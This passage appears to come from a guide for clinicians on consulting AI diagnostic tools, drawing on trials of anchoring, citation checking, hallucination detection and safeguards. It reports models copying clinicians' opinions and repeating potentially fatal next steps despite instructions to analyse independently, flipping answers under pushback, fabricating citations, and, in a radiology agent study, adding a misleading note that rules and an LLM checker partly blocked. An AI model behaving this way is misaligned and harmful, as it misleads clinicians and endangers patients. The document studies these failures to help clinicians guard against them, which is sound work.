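A yes from the tool is also less reliable when the disease is rare. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 patients with these findings have the disease, and that the tool answers yes for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, it would answer yes for about 102, of whom only about 2 would have the disease. The doctor can learn more by asking the tool which findings count against the diagnosis, what else could cause the same findings and which test would settle the question.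 The doctor should then rely on that test to confirm the diagnosis.

The third request might come from the daughter of a man with advanced lung cancer. She asks how long he has, and the doctor considers pasting the patient's notes into a chatbot and asking it. The doctor could instead ask the tool which validated scores apply and where the notes record their inputs, and then calculate the score. If the patient also has heart failure, which the score does not include, the doctor can adjust the estimate and explain why. The doctor would then give the daughter a range, such as "probably some months, possibly more than a year", explain where it came from, and revise it if her father responds to treatment.

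## When to consult the tool: before or after forming your own opinion

A clinician can consult the tool straight away, or form an opinion first and then compare it with the tool's answer. The order matters because a second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. A clinician who has read the tool's answer may interpret the patient's findings in light of it, and a tool that has been given the clinician's diagnosis may repeat it only because it was given. Psychologists call this influence of an earlier judgement on a later one anchoring.

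An invented example shows how much copying can cost. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases. The clinician picks the right one 75% of the time, the tool does so 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 94%.

Now suppose the tool copies the clinician's diagnosis in a random half of cases. The two agree more often, but when they agree, they are right only 83% of the time. A match looks equally reassuring to the clinician whether or not the tool copied the diagnosis.

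### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. The tool was GPT-4 with a long set of standing instructions and no retraining. It analysed each case and gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then set its analysis beside the clinician's in a table showing where the two agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. After that, the clinician could question it freely.

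The analysis covered 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. In the tool-first arm, 27 physicians pasted in the case and could read the tool's analysis before writing their own. In the clinician-first arm, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the tool and kept or revised what they had written. Graders scored each answer on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing where the answer came from.

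| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then tool | 82% |
| Tool first, then clinician | 85% |
| Tool alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the tool alone, which appears to be the median. The three-point gap between consulting the tool before and after forming an opinion could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the tool-first arm scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. If anything, this trial favours reading the tool's answer first.

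The 75% is the clinician-first arm's own score before those physicians saw the tool, not the score of a separate control group, so part of their seven-point gain may come from taking a second look at the case. After physicians in this arm consulted the tool, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, or about 8%.

One possible reason thinking first brought no advantage is that the clinician's answers may have influenced the tool's. In an unplanned analysis of transcripts from 29 sampled cases in each arm, Everett and colleagues found that the tool's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. Next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first. The tool's answers overlapped more with the clinician's even though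 its standing instructions were to disregard them.

The clinician-first arm therefore changed two things at once, because physicians formed their own view before reading the tool's answer and also gave the tool their conclusions. The trial did not include an arm in which the clinician answers first and gives the tool only the case, which would prevent either initial answer from influencing the other.

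### What happens when physicians see the answer first

The dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 comes closer to that arrangement, because its AI worked from the image and never received the participant's diagnosis. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 images. One group answered without help and then saw the AI's suggestion. The other saw the suggestion with the image, answered, and then reconsidered with the suggestion hidden. The suggestion appeared by itself, with a heat map, with similar images or with an explanation written by an LLM.

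The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy, but it affected how many physicians deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues called a physician deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. With LLM explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when physicians consulted the AI first, the largest increase for any type of explanation.

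The 19-point difference is uncertain because the study spread the physicians over eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 people in each, so it amounts to roughly four physicians. The label also covers physicians whom the AI never swayed. Working alone, these physicians put the right condition first only 11.5% of the time, and many would have missed the few images that the AI got wrong with or without its advice. This low accuracy also weakens the finding that physicians held steady when the AI was wrong, since they had few right answers to lose. The problem with the label affects both orders, though, so the difference between them is still some evidence that order matters.

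Liu and colleagues, however, analysed 52 clinical studies of older kinds of medical AI and found that clinicians gained more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first (abstract reproduced in an online post by Fitton, 2025).

These results are compatible if committing to an answer makes clinicians more likely to keep it, whether it is right or wrong. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the tool could correct 20 of the clinician's mistakes and spoil 10 right answers, and the clinician's score rose from 70 to 81 at an adoption rate of 75% and a resistance rate of 60%. Suppose those are the rates for reading the tool first, and that thinking first changes them to 65% and 80%:

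clinician first: 70 + (0.65 × 20) − (0.20 × 10) = 81

Both orders produce the same score but different errors. A clinician who thinks first gives up two right answers instead of four, but leaves two more of their own mistakes uncorrected. With a much better tool, those uncorrected mistakes would outweigh the right answers kept. The rates here are invented, and none of these studies measured both rates under both orders with a current LLM.

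Clinicians still have good reasons to form their own opinion before consulting the tool. Doing so delays the tool's answer by only a minute or so, and once they have read that answer, they can no longer form an opinion without its influence. Listing possible diagnoses beforehand also makes it easier to notice any that the tool omits. Trials so far have not shown that thinking first makes the final answer more accurate, so the case for it rests on these arguments and on the evidence about deference.

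### How the clinician's opinion changes the tool's answer

A clinician who types "I think this is pneumonia" gives the tool an opinion that can steer its recommendations. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers tested eight models in 21 configurations and ran each case 20 times under each of three conditions.

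In the first condition, the models received only the case. In the second, they also received the diagnoses and next steps of expert clinicians. In the third, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the experts' list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose, most of them potentially harmful. The researchers told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

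Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain is copying, because the list the model received included the correct diagnosis. Misleading input lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. The share fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it fell by 10.4 points with reasoning mode off and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings.

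The harmful next steps are more worrying. Of the steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one of its 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. These percentages are rough because they appear to come from only 27 steps. But a clinician who proposed one of these steps and then saw it in the tool's plan could easily mistake it for independent support.

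#### Saying that you are unsure

Lopez and colleagues then added a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", to the clinician's input for GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, included the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of answers when given only the case, 67.3% with misleading input, and 73.0% with misleading input and the statement of doubt.

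The researchers also tested a system instruction that described the user as inexperienced, both alone and combined with the statement of doubt. Across the three prompts, the share of mildly harmful steps that the models repeated at least once fell from 53% to 21%. The share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 30% to 24%, and one of the prompts raised it for GPT-5. The statement of doubt is therefore worth adding when a question has to include an opinion, but it is least effective against the most dangerous advice.

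Leaving the clinician's opinion out of the prompt is safer, and the clinician loses little. If the correct diagnosis is already on their list, they gain nothing when the tool copies it. Sharing opinions may be more useful at a later stage. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, an article about research by Lam and colleagues, reports that pooled input from several clinicians helped models rank diagnoses.

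#### Arguing with the tool

Many clinicians who get an unwelcome answer will ask the model whether it could be something else. How much they learn from the reply depends on the model. Lopez and colleagues argued for the right diagnosis when a model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. GPT-4o switched in 100% of the cases where it had been wrong and 97% of those where it had been right, so a switch was almost worthless as evidence. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 switched in about 27% and 6% of these cases, respectively, which made them harder to correct but made a switch stronger evidence that the first answer was wrong.

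These results all come from simulations with tidy, well-written arguments. The researchers did not measure what clinicians did with the answers, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may copy the user's opinion less. A clinician who doesn't know how the tool behaves can avoid the problem by getting its first answer before sharing an opinion.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

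Protecting the clinician's independence leads to worse decisions if they then disregard a better answer from the tool. *First, do NOHARM* includes a randomised crossover study in which 101 US physicians in general disciplines, such as family medicine, each wrote management plans for six of the benchmark's specialist consultation cases. They did two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with a chat window for GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI.

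Physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the arm that didn't. However, some did not use it, and those who did chat with GPT-5.4 sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with better plans. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 made many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out. Even with AI, the physicians scored below many AI systems working alone.

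Wu and colleagues also calculated how each physician's plan would have scored if the physician had added every recommendation from the chat. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it. The physicians' plans and the chats therefore each contained useful recommendations that the other lacked.

Part of the physicians' shortfall may be that they didn't write down everything they would have done. Some of their omissions, like some of the LLMs', may be counselling and follow-up that went unstated, although the instructions asked for completeness. The ratings also ignored financial cost, so the score doesn't reflect the expense of a long list of tests. The combined plans are best read as an upper limit, and clinicians should judge each item on a tool's list before adding it to a plan.

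#### Earlier trials and pooled results

Earlier research also found this gap between what the tools can do and what clinicians get from them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with an LLM had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues on patient care decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

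Everett and colleagues reused the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial and credit their better result to a tool designed for collaboration. That may be right, but their physicians were also more likely to have used generative AI before. In the 2024 trial, 32% of participants had never used it, compared with 8% in the later one.

The pooled trial evidence is limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers ten eligible studies published up to June 2025, but only two or three measured any given outcome in a comparable way. On combined measures of diagnosis and management, clinicians with an LLM scored 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians without one (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in a new setting, runs from −32 to +41 points, so a hospital could see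 a large benefit or a large loss. For diagnostic accuracy alone, the two available studies were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a larger meta-analysis of 15 studies and 498 physicians, is a little more informative. It found a small but statistically significant average gain of 0.20 standard deviations.

#### Combining answers without a discussion

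If the clinician and the AI tool each contribute something, one option is to collect their answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) found that groups combining human and AI diagnoses were the most accurate on written cases.

A simple rule for combining the clinician's list with the tool's gives a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. If the clinician lists pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart failure, and the tool lists pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism, pneumonia leads with 1.5 points and pulmonary embolism follows with 1.33. The rule makes it harder for clinicians to favour their own answer because it is theirs. Clinicians shouldn't use it to decide what to rule out, though. Pulmonary embolism, a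 clot in the lung, can kill within hours, so it would need attention even if it came last on both lists.

### Whether to overrule a better tool

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians using the tool scored no higher than the tool alone. In *First, do NOHARM*, they scored lower than many tools. These results suggest an argument that patients would do better if clinicians stopped overriding the tool, because when the tool is more accurate than the clinician, each override is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Research outside medicine offers some support. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in many fields, which found that people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average slightly worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

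The first objection is that vignette studies leave out context. Clinician and tool read the same text, so a clinician who overrules the tool has no extra information to justify doing so. On a ward, the clinician may have noticed that the patient looks grey, or know that she stopped taking her tablets last week. Even the NOHARM team had to add details to some of its cases to make them clear enough for people to judge.

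An average over selected cases can't show whether the clinician or the tool is more likely to be right about the next patient. Everett and colleagues used six cases, all with an established diagnosis, and scored the tool alone on 30 answers. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that in the dermatology study, AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did much better when a case had atypical symptoms or the image had unrelated features. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people who have access to it on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth or depth of practice.

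Vignettes also include facts that someone had to gather. If a case reports that the pain came on suddenly and that the pulse is weaker in the left arm than in the right, a clinician has already asked about the onset and felt both wrists. The tool is scored only on what it does with those findings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is closer to practice because physicians conducted simulated consultations. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. So AI can still help outside a written case, but this result doesn't show that the tool could have managed without the physician.

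These objections justify overruling the tool when the clinician can name the fact it lacked or the source it contradicts, but not overruling it out of habit. A clinician who can name a missing fact can also start a new chat, add the fact to the original question and see whether the answer changes.

A disagreement between clinician and tool is valuable even when the tool is less accurate than the clinician. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared experts' initial diagnoses on 200 hospital cases with those of ConfiDx, an LLM system, and found that the experts working alone were more accurate.

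| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Share of experts' diagnoses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfiDx agreed | 148 | 10 | 6% |
| ConfiDx disagreed | 14 | 28 | 67% |

When ConfiDx disagreed with an expert, the chance that the expert was wrong rose from 19% to 67%. That did not show that ConfiDx was right. ConfiDx was less accurate overall, so both were probably wrong in many of those 28 cases. Help from ConfiDx also did not substantially improve the experts' diagnostic accuracy, so a disagreement has little value as a warning unless it leads the expert to do something more useful than choose between the two answers.

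### A procedure for consulting the tool

The evidence supports a procedure with four steps, some of it much better than others. None of these trials tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Record a provisional opinion and your confidence in it | Fewer physicians deferred to the AI when they answered first (Xu and colleagues), but final accuracy was no better | Recording confidence makes it easier to judge a later disagreement |
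| Give the tool the facts without your conclusion | In simulations, misleading opinions made many models' answers worse (Lopez and colleagues) | Withholding the opinion leads to better decisions by clinicians |
| Compare the two answers item by item | Disagreement was a warning sign in 200 cases (*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*) | Going through every item stops clinicians from leaving out good advice |
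| Send a serious disagreement to another clinician | Not tested in these studies | The whole step, which Xu and colleagues suggest as a design for future systems |

Suppose a GP sees a 68-year-old man with a hot, swollen knee. He has had gout before and takes a diuretic, which raises the risk of gout. Before opening the tool, she writes "gout, about 75% sure; joint infection possible". One line is enough, but it should include the most dangerous alternative and what she would do next.

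She then types in the facts: his age, his drugs, a temperature of 37.9 °C, the earlier attacks of gout, and a steroid injection into the same knee ten days ago. She includes the earlier attacks because they are part of his history, but leaves out her current diagnosis. She also includes any findings that fit gout poorly, because the choice of facts alone can lead the tool towards a diagnosis. She asks for the possible causes, the findings for and against each, and the next step.

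The tool puts joint infection first because of the injection. She goes through its list and marks each item as accepted, rejected or to be checked, with a reason for each rejection. This takes longer than just reading the answer, but it's the only part of the procedure aimed at the kind of omissions found in the NOHARM study. If her answer and the tool's had matched, she would still have checked the dangerous alternatives, since both could have missed the same thing.

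A disagreement is serious if the two answers lead to different actions and the wrong action could cause lasting harm. This disagreement meets both conditions. Gout would mean anti-inflammatory tablets at home, while a suspected infection means that someone must draw fluid from the joint the same day. She calls the on-call specialist and describes the patient before mentioning either diagnosis, because a colleague can anchor on an earlier opinion just as she can. Even if the specialist agrees with one of the answers, that majority doesn't settle the matter, though the test on the joint fluid may.

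A clinician who has no opinion to record, especially outside their specialty, can write down what they would do if the tool were unavailable, even if that is only "refer to dermatology this week". When the tool is built into the patient record, its advice and the clinician's opinion are harder to keep independent, because the tool may show advice before anyone asks and the notes it reads often contain earlier doctors' diagnoses. The clinician can form a view before opening the advice panel, and if the tool's answer matches an old diagnosis in the chart, treat the match as weak support.

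The procedure also takes time. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent ten to twelve minutes on each case, longer than many GP appointments. Finding the name of a guideline doesn't justify that much effort, and a clinician whose patient is collapsing should treat the patient and call for help. The full procedure is for diagnoses and treatment decisions where there is time to think and a mistake could do serious harm.

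## How to check an answer before acting on it

After comparing the tool's answer with their own, a clinician usually has a few items left that they can neither accept nor reject. Checking each one involves up to four questions. Does the cited source exist and contain the claim? Does the answer reflect what the source means? Does the conclusion follow for this patient? What does the answer leave out?

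Ashoo, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, poses the first three questions and argues that each is harder than the last. Anyone who can open a link can confirm that a source exists. Judging the AI's interpretation of it takes enough knowledge of research to notice, for example, that a trial excluded patients like this one. Judging the conclusion means combining the evidence with the patient's circumstances, which is much of the work the clinician hoped to avoid by using AI. Ashoo's list doesn't cover omissions, the most common severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark, so they need a separate check.

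### One answer, four checks

Suppose a 38-year-old woman has a first blood clot in her leg. Her record shows that on two occasions she tested positive on all three standard tests for antiphospholipid antibodies, which make blood more likely to clot. A hospital doctor pastes the record into an AI tool and asks which anticoagulant to start. The tool recommends apixaban, a tablet that needs no routine blood monitoring, and cites a guideline on leg clots and a large randomised trial.

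The doctor opens both links. The guideline exists and recommends apixaban or a similar drug for most patients with a leg clot. The trial exists too, and its summary contains the result the tool quoted.

She then checks the interpretation by reading who took part in the trial and what the researchers compared. Apixaban prevented further clots about as well as warfarin, the older treatment, and caused less major bleeding, as the tool wrote. Every sentence in the answer is true so far, but few participants had a known clotting disorder.

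She checks the conclusion by asking how her patient differs from the typical patient in these sources, and searches the guideline for "antiphospholipid". A later page advises warfarin for patients with this pattern of antibodies, because drugs in the same class as apixaban have led to more strokes and other arterial clots in them. The tool's recommendation is wrong, even though the tool had the antibody results and cited a document that contains the exception.

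Finally, she compares the answer with a list of what any anticoagulant plan should cover: dose, interactions, duration, monitoring, pregnancy and contraception. The answer omits contraception, which matters here because oestrogen raises the risk of clots and warfarin can harm a foetus. The list should come from a guideline or the doctor's knowledge, since the tool could leave the same item out of its own list.

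### What a genuine citation shows

Checking that a source exists is still worthwhile. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers 300 citations on intensive care for brain conditions. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its citations, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. With less serious inaccuracies included, the rates rise to 23%, 69% and 73%.

A faulty reference also suggests that the answer itself may be wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 answered 78.3% of 203 orthopaedic exam questions correctly. The researchers checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and 44 of the right ones, and found fabricated or misrepresented sources in 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right ones they checked.

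If those rates held for the whole exam, finding a faulty reference would raise the chance that an answer was wrong from 22% to about 47%, and finding that the references were accurate would lower it to about 14%. A faulty reference is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer. Accurate references are only modest reassurance, because half of GPT-5's wrong answers had them too, as the apixaban recommendation did.

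Ashoo also cites a finding that evidence supported only 60% to 65% of models' statements. It comes from *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026), which tested assessments of research trials, not clinical advice. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 used a standard questionnaire to judge the risk of bias in 97 randomised trials. For each judgement, a search program picked the five best-matching passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 assessed whether those passages supported the judgement.

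Many of the unsupported judgements were still right. When the researchers simplified the ratings to two categories, GPT-5's overall verdicts agreed with human reviewers every time, but the passages supported only about 63% of them. The search probably explains part of this gap, because support rose as the program supplied more passages. GPT-5 was also grading its own judgements along with those of the other models. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a clinical answer is unfounded, but it does show that a model can be right even when its stated reasons can't be traced to the document.

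*Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* gives a much lower figure. Four models wrote reports on the blood results of 36 patients, and an automated system classed only 2.7% of 3,035 claims as unsupported. That system searched the scientific literature for evidence and had a middle category, "plausible", whereas Liang and colleagues required support from one particular document. Clinicians need the stricter test for claims about a patient, because the literature can't show whether this woman has had a previous bleed, though her record may.

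### How citations affect physicians' decisions

Chanda and colleagues built a dermatology tool called CORA to study how physicians use citations. It searches guidelines and a textbook, answers from the passages it finds, and shows the user those passages. In the August 2026 study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

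The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and only one got worse. CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, by the study's counts, so the physicians still missed some of the available benefit.

The citations had opposite effects depending on whether CORA was right:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
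|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate (physician first wrong, CORA right) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance rate (physician first right, CORA wrong) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When no citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians almost always kept their own right one. When a citation did seem to support it, they abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases. (The table accounts for 17 of the 23 harmful changes. In the other six, the physician dropped a right answer that CORA had also given.)

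The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The cause is less clear because the researchers didn't vary the citations experimentally. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

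Even when a citation seemed supportive, physicians adopted many more right answers than wrong ones, so the results don't support hiding sources. Patients would benefit overall only if the damage from one harmful change is, on average, less than the good from about 4.8 corrections (110 corrections / 23 harmful changes).

The study also supports the orthopaedic finding that wrong answers can come with sound references. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the published percentages imply that 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had a citation that most raters considered supportive. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can cover the right disease and the right drug without establishing the claim. A stricter test is to ask whether the passage would still be true if the answer were wrong. The apixaban trial fails this test because its result would still be true if the patient needed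 warfarin.

A model highlighted the relevant sentences in the passages for the physicians, which is more help than most clinicians get, but the researchers hid the names of the sources and told the physicians not to consult anything else. The questions also came from the 45% of the question bank for which the search had found enough evidence, so citations in everyday use may well be worse. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

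### Why an explanation is not a record of the reasoning

Clinicians often check an answer by asking the tool to explain it. As Ashoo notes, the model generates the explanation too, so it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. If a doctor asks why the tool recommended apixaban, for example, the model has no record of its original computation. It produces a likely continuation of the conversation, which is a standard medical argument for apixaban.

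Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are a partial exception. They generate the answer from text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the written reasoning can still leave out something that influenced the answer, such as a diagnosis the clinician mentioned in the question.

A clinician can test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it and asking again in a new chat. Suppose the tool recommends apixaban, and the stated reason is that the patient has never had a serious bleed. If it still recommends apixaban after the clinician adds a recent stomach bleed, that reason probably had little influence on the first answer. One repeat isn't conclusive, because answers also vary by chance.

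Clinicians can use an AI's explanation as a list of claims to check, but a persuasive explanation is not evidence that the answer is right. In the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, LLM explanations increased physicians' deference to the AI most when physicians saw its suggestion first.

### Warning signals

In a September 2026 study that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of GPT-4o's hallucinations, so a signal showing which answers to check closely could be valuable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of such a signal with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

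The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating and traffic light for each case. The light reflected three models' average confidence in the recommendation. Two were from other companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but the third was GPT-5.1 itself. Under the trial's registered protocol, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were completely confident.

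Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, though the two trials used different models. The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with sound and flawed recommendations. If all of it came from the flawed ones, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points.

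This result doesn't show what happened when the light was wrong, which matters most for safety. A green light on a wrong recommendation might lower physicians' resistance to it, as supportive-looking citations seemed to do in the CORA study. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure shown with it.

Planted errors are probably an easy test for this kind of signal, because a rating model that would have diagnosed the case correctly has a good chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the rating models may well make the same one, especially GPT-5.1.

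### Automated checks

#### Asking repeatedly and comparing meanings

Software can put the same question to a model several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how much they vary. A common measure is semantic entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada and answers Toronto twice, Montreal once and Vancouver once. H is then 1.5, which is a correct sign of a problem. The capital is Ottawa, so even the most common answer is wrong. It is therefore better to treat disagreement as a warning than to accept the most common answer.

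This check misses errors that the model repeats every time it is asked. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often this happens on seven general, non-medical datasets. Among the questions on which the model hallucinated, 39% to 99%, depending on the dataset, had repeated answers that all meant the same thing, which gave a semantic entropy of zero.

Medical questions have the same problem. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight answers to each question. On three sets of medical exam questions, all eight agreed more than half the time, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A model trained for medicine did better, with 6.2% of its unanimous answers wrong on one of the easier sets.

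Rewording the question exposes some errors that repeating it misses, but it won't expose wrong answers that recur however the question is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes these from wrong answers that become right when someone rephrases the question.

Adding contrary evidence to a question can help reveal a wrong answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, adding retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Instructing the model to act as devil's advocate overturned none of 746. A clinician who doubts an answer will therefore probably learn more by finding a source that disagrees and adding it to the question than by asking the model to criticise itself. However, counter-evidence left most of the wrong answers unchanged, and a changed answer is only weak evidence that the first was wrong when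 it comes from a model like GPT-4o, which changed its answer in response to almost any argument.

#### Using a second model as a checker

A model from another company should catch errors that only the first model makes. In the NOHARM study, review by a different model did slightly better than self-review. This check is less effective the more often different models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on a set of general tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Being from the same company raised the overlap by only two percentage points, so a checker from another company is less independent than it seems. More accurate models also tended to share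 wrong answers more often.

A vote among many models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, including many that the vote got wrong. Results may differ in medicine, but models probably share errors there too, for example when they learned from the same outdated guidelines.

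Some AI systems check their own output. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested systems of this kind that also plan their work and use tools. The checks removed 89.9% of hallucinations, but hallucinations remained common. In one set of simulated consultations, the most accurate system took 69 seconds per case, compared with 32 seconds for the model it was built on, and its gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

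#### Fixed rules

A rule-based check compares specific items without using a language model. For example, it can compare a prescribed dose with the maximum for the patient's weight and kidney function, or check that a surgical plan names the same side of the body as the scan report. It gives the same result every time and doesn't share the language model's errors. But it only covers problems that someone has written a rule for, so a dose check would pass a normal dose of apixaban for the woman with antiphospholipid antibodies. It also can't correct bad data. If the weight in the record is two years old, the dose limit may be wrong.

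*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested rules and an LLM checker together. Six current models completed simulated radiology paperwork, such as recording whether someone had told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. Many cases included a misleading document. The researchers ran every case with basic access controls only, then with 11 rules added, and then with the rules and the checker.

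| Safeguards | Runs with a severe error | Blocks that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls only | 19.4% | No blocks |
| With rules | 16.7% | 64% |
| With rules and LLM checker | 13.2% | 68% |

The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the combined drop of about six percentage points probably isn't. In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected clot in the lung, and nobody had recorded telling the treating doctor. A model added a note to the scan's record about a different finding that someone had communicated the day before. The note could have suggested that the doctor already knew about the scan, but a rule blocked it because it cited a report from another examination.

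The safeguards did much less against believable false information. In one set of runs, an outside letter named the wrong side for a collapsed lung, while the hospital's own report named the right one. Across all the cases with misleading documents, the models opened the misleading document equally often whether or not the run ended in a severe error, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements cited it as their source. As in the apixaban case, a wrong conclusion cited a real source. Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of these runs ended in a severe error. The researchers tried a larger model as the checker for two of the six models, but it did no better.

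The many unnecessary blocks did little harm in the simulation because the models could revise and resubmit. In a hospital, where a person might have to review each block, staff could start dismissing them without reading them.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Ashoo asks why anyone would use AI if checking its answer means reading the studies, weighing them and reaching an independent conclusion. He is right that, for some tasks, AI saves little work if the answer has to be checked this way.

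Suppose a task takes U minutes unaided. With the tool, the clinician spends r minutes asking the question and reading the answer, and c minutes checking it. If a share f of answers fail the check, and the clinician then does the task unaided, the tool saves time on average when

r + c < (1 − f) × U.

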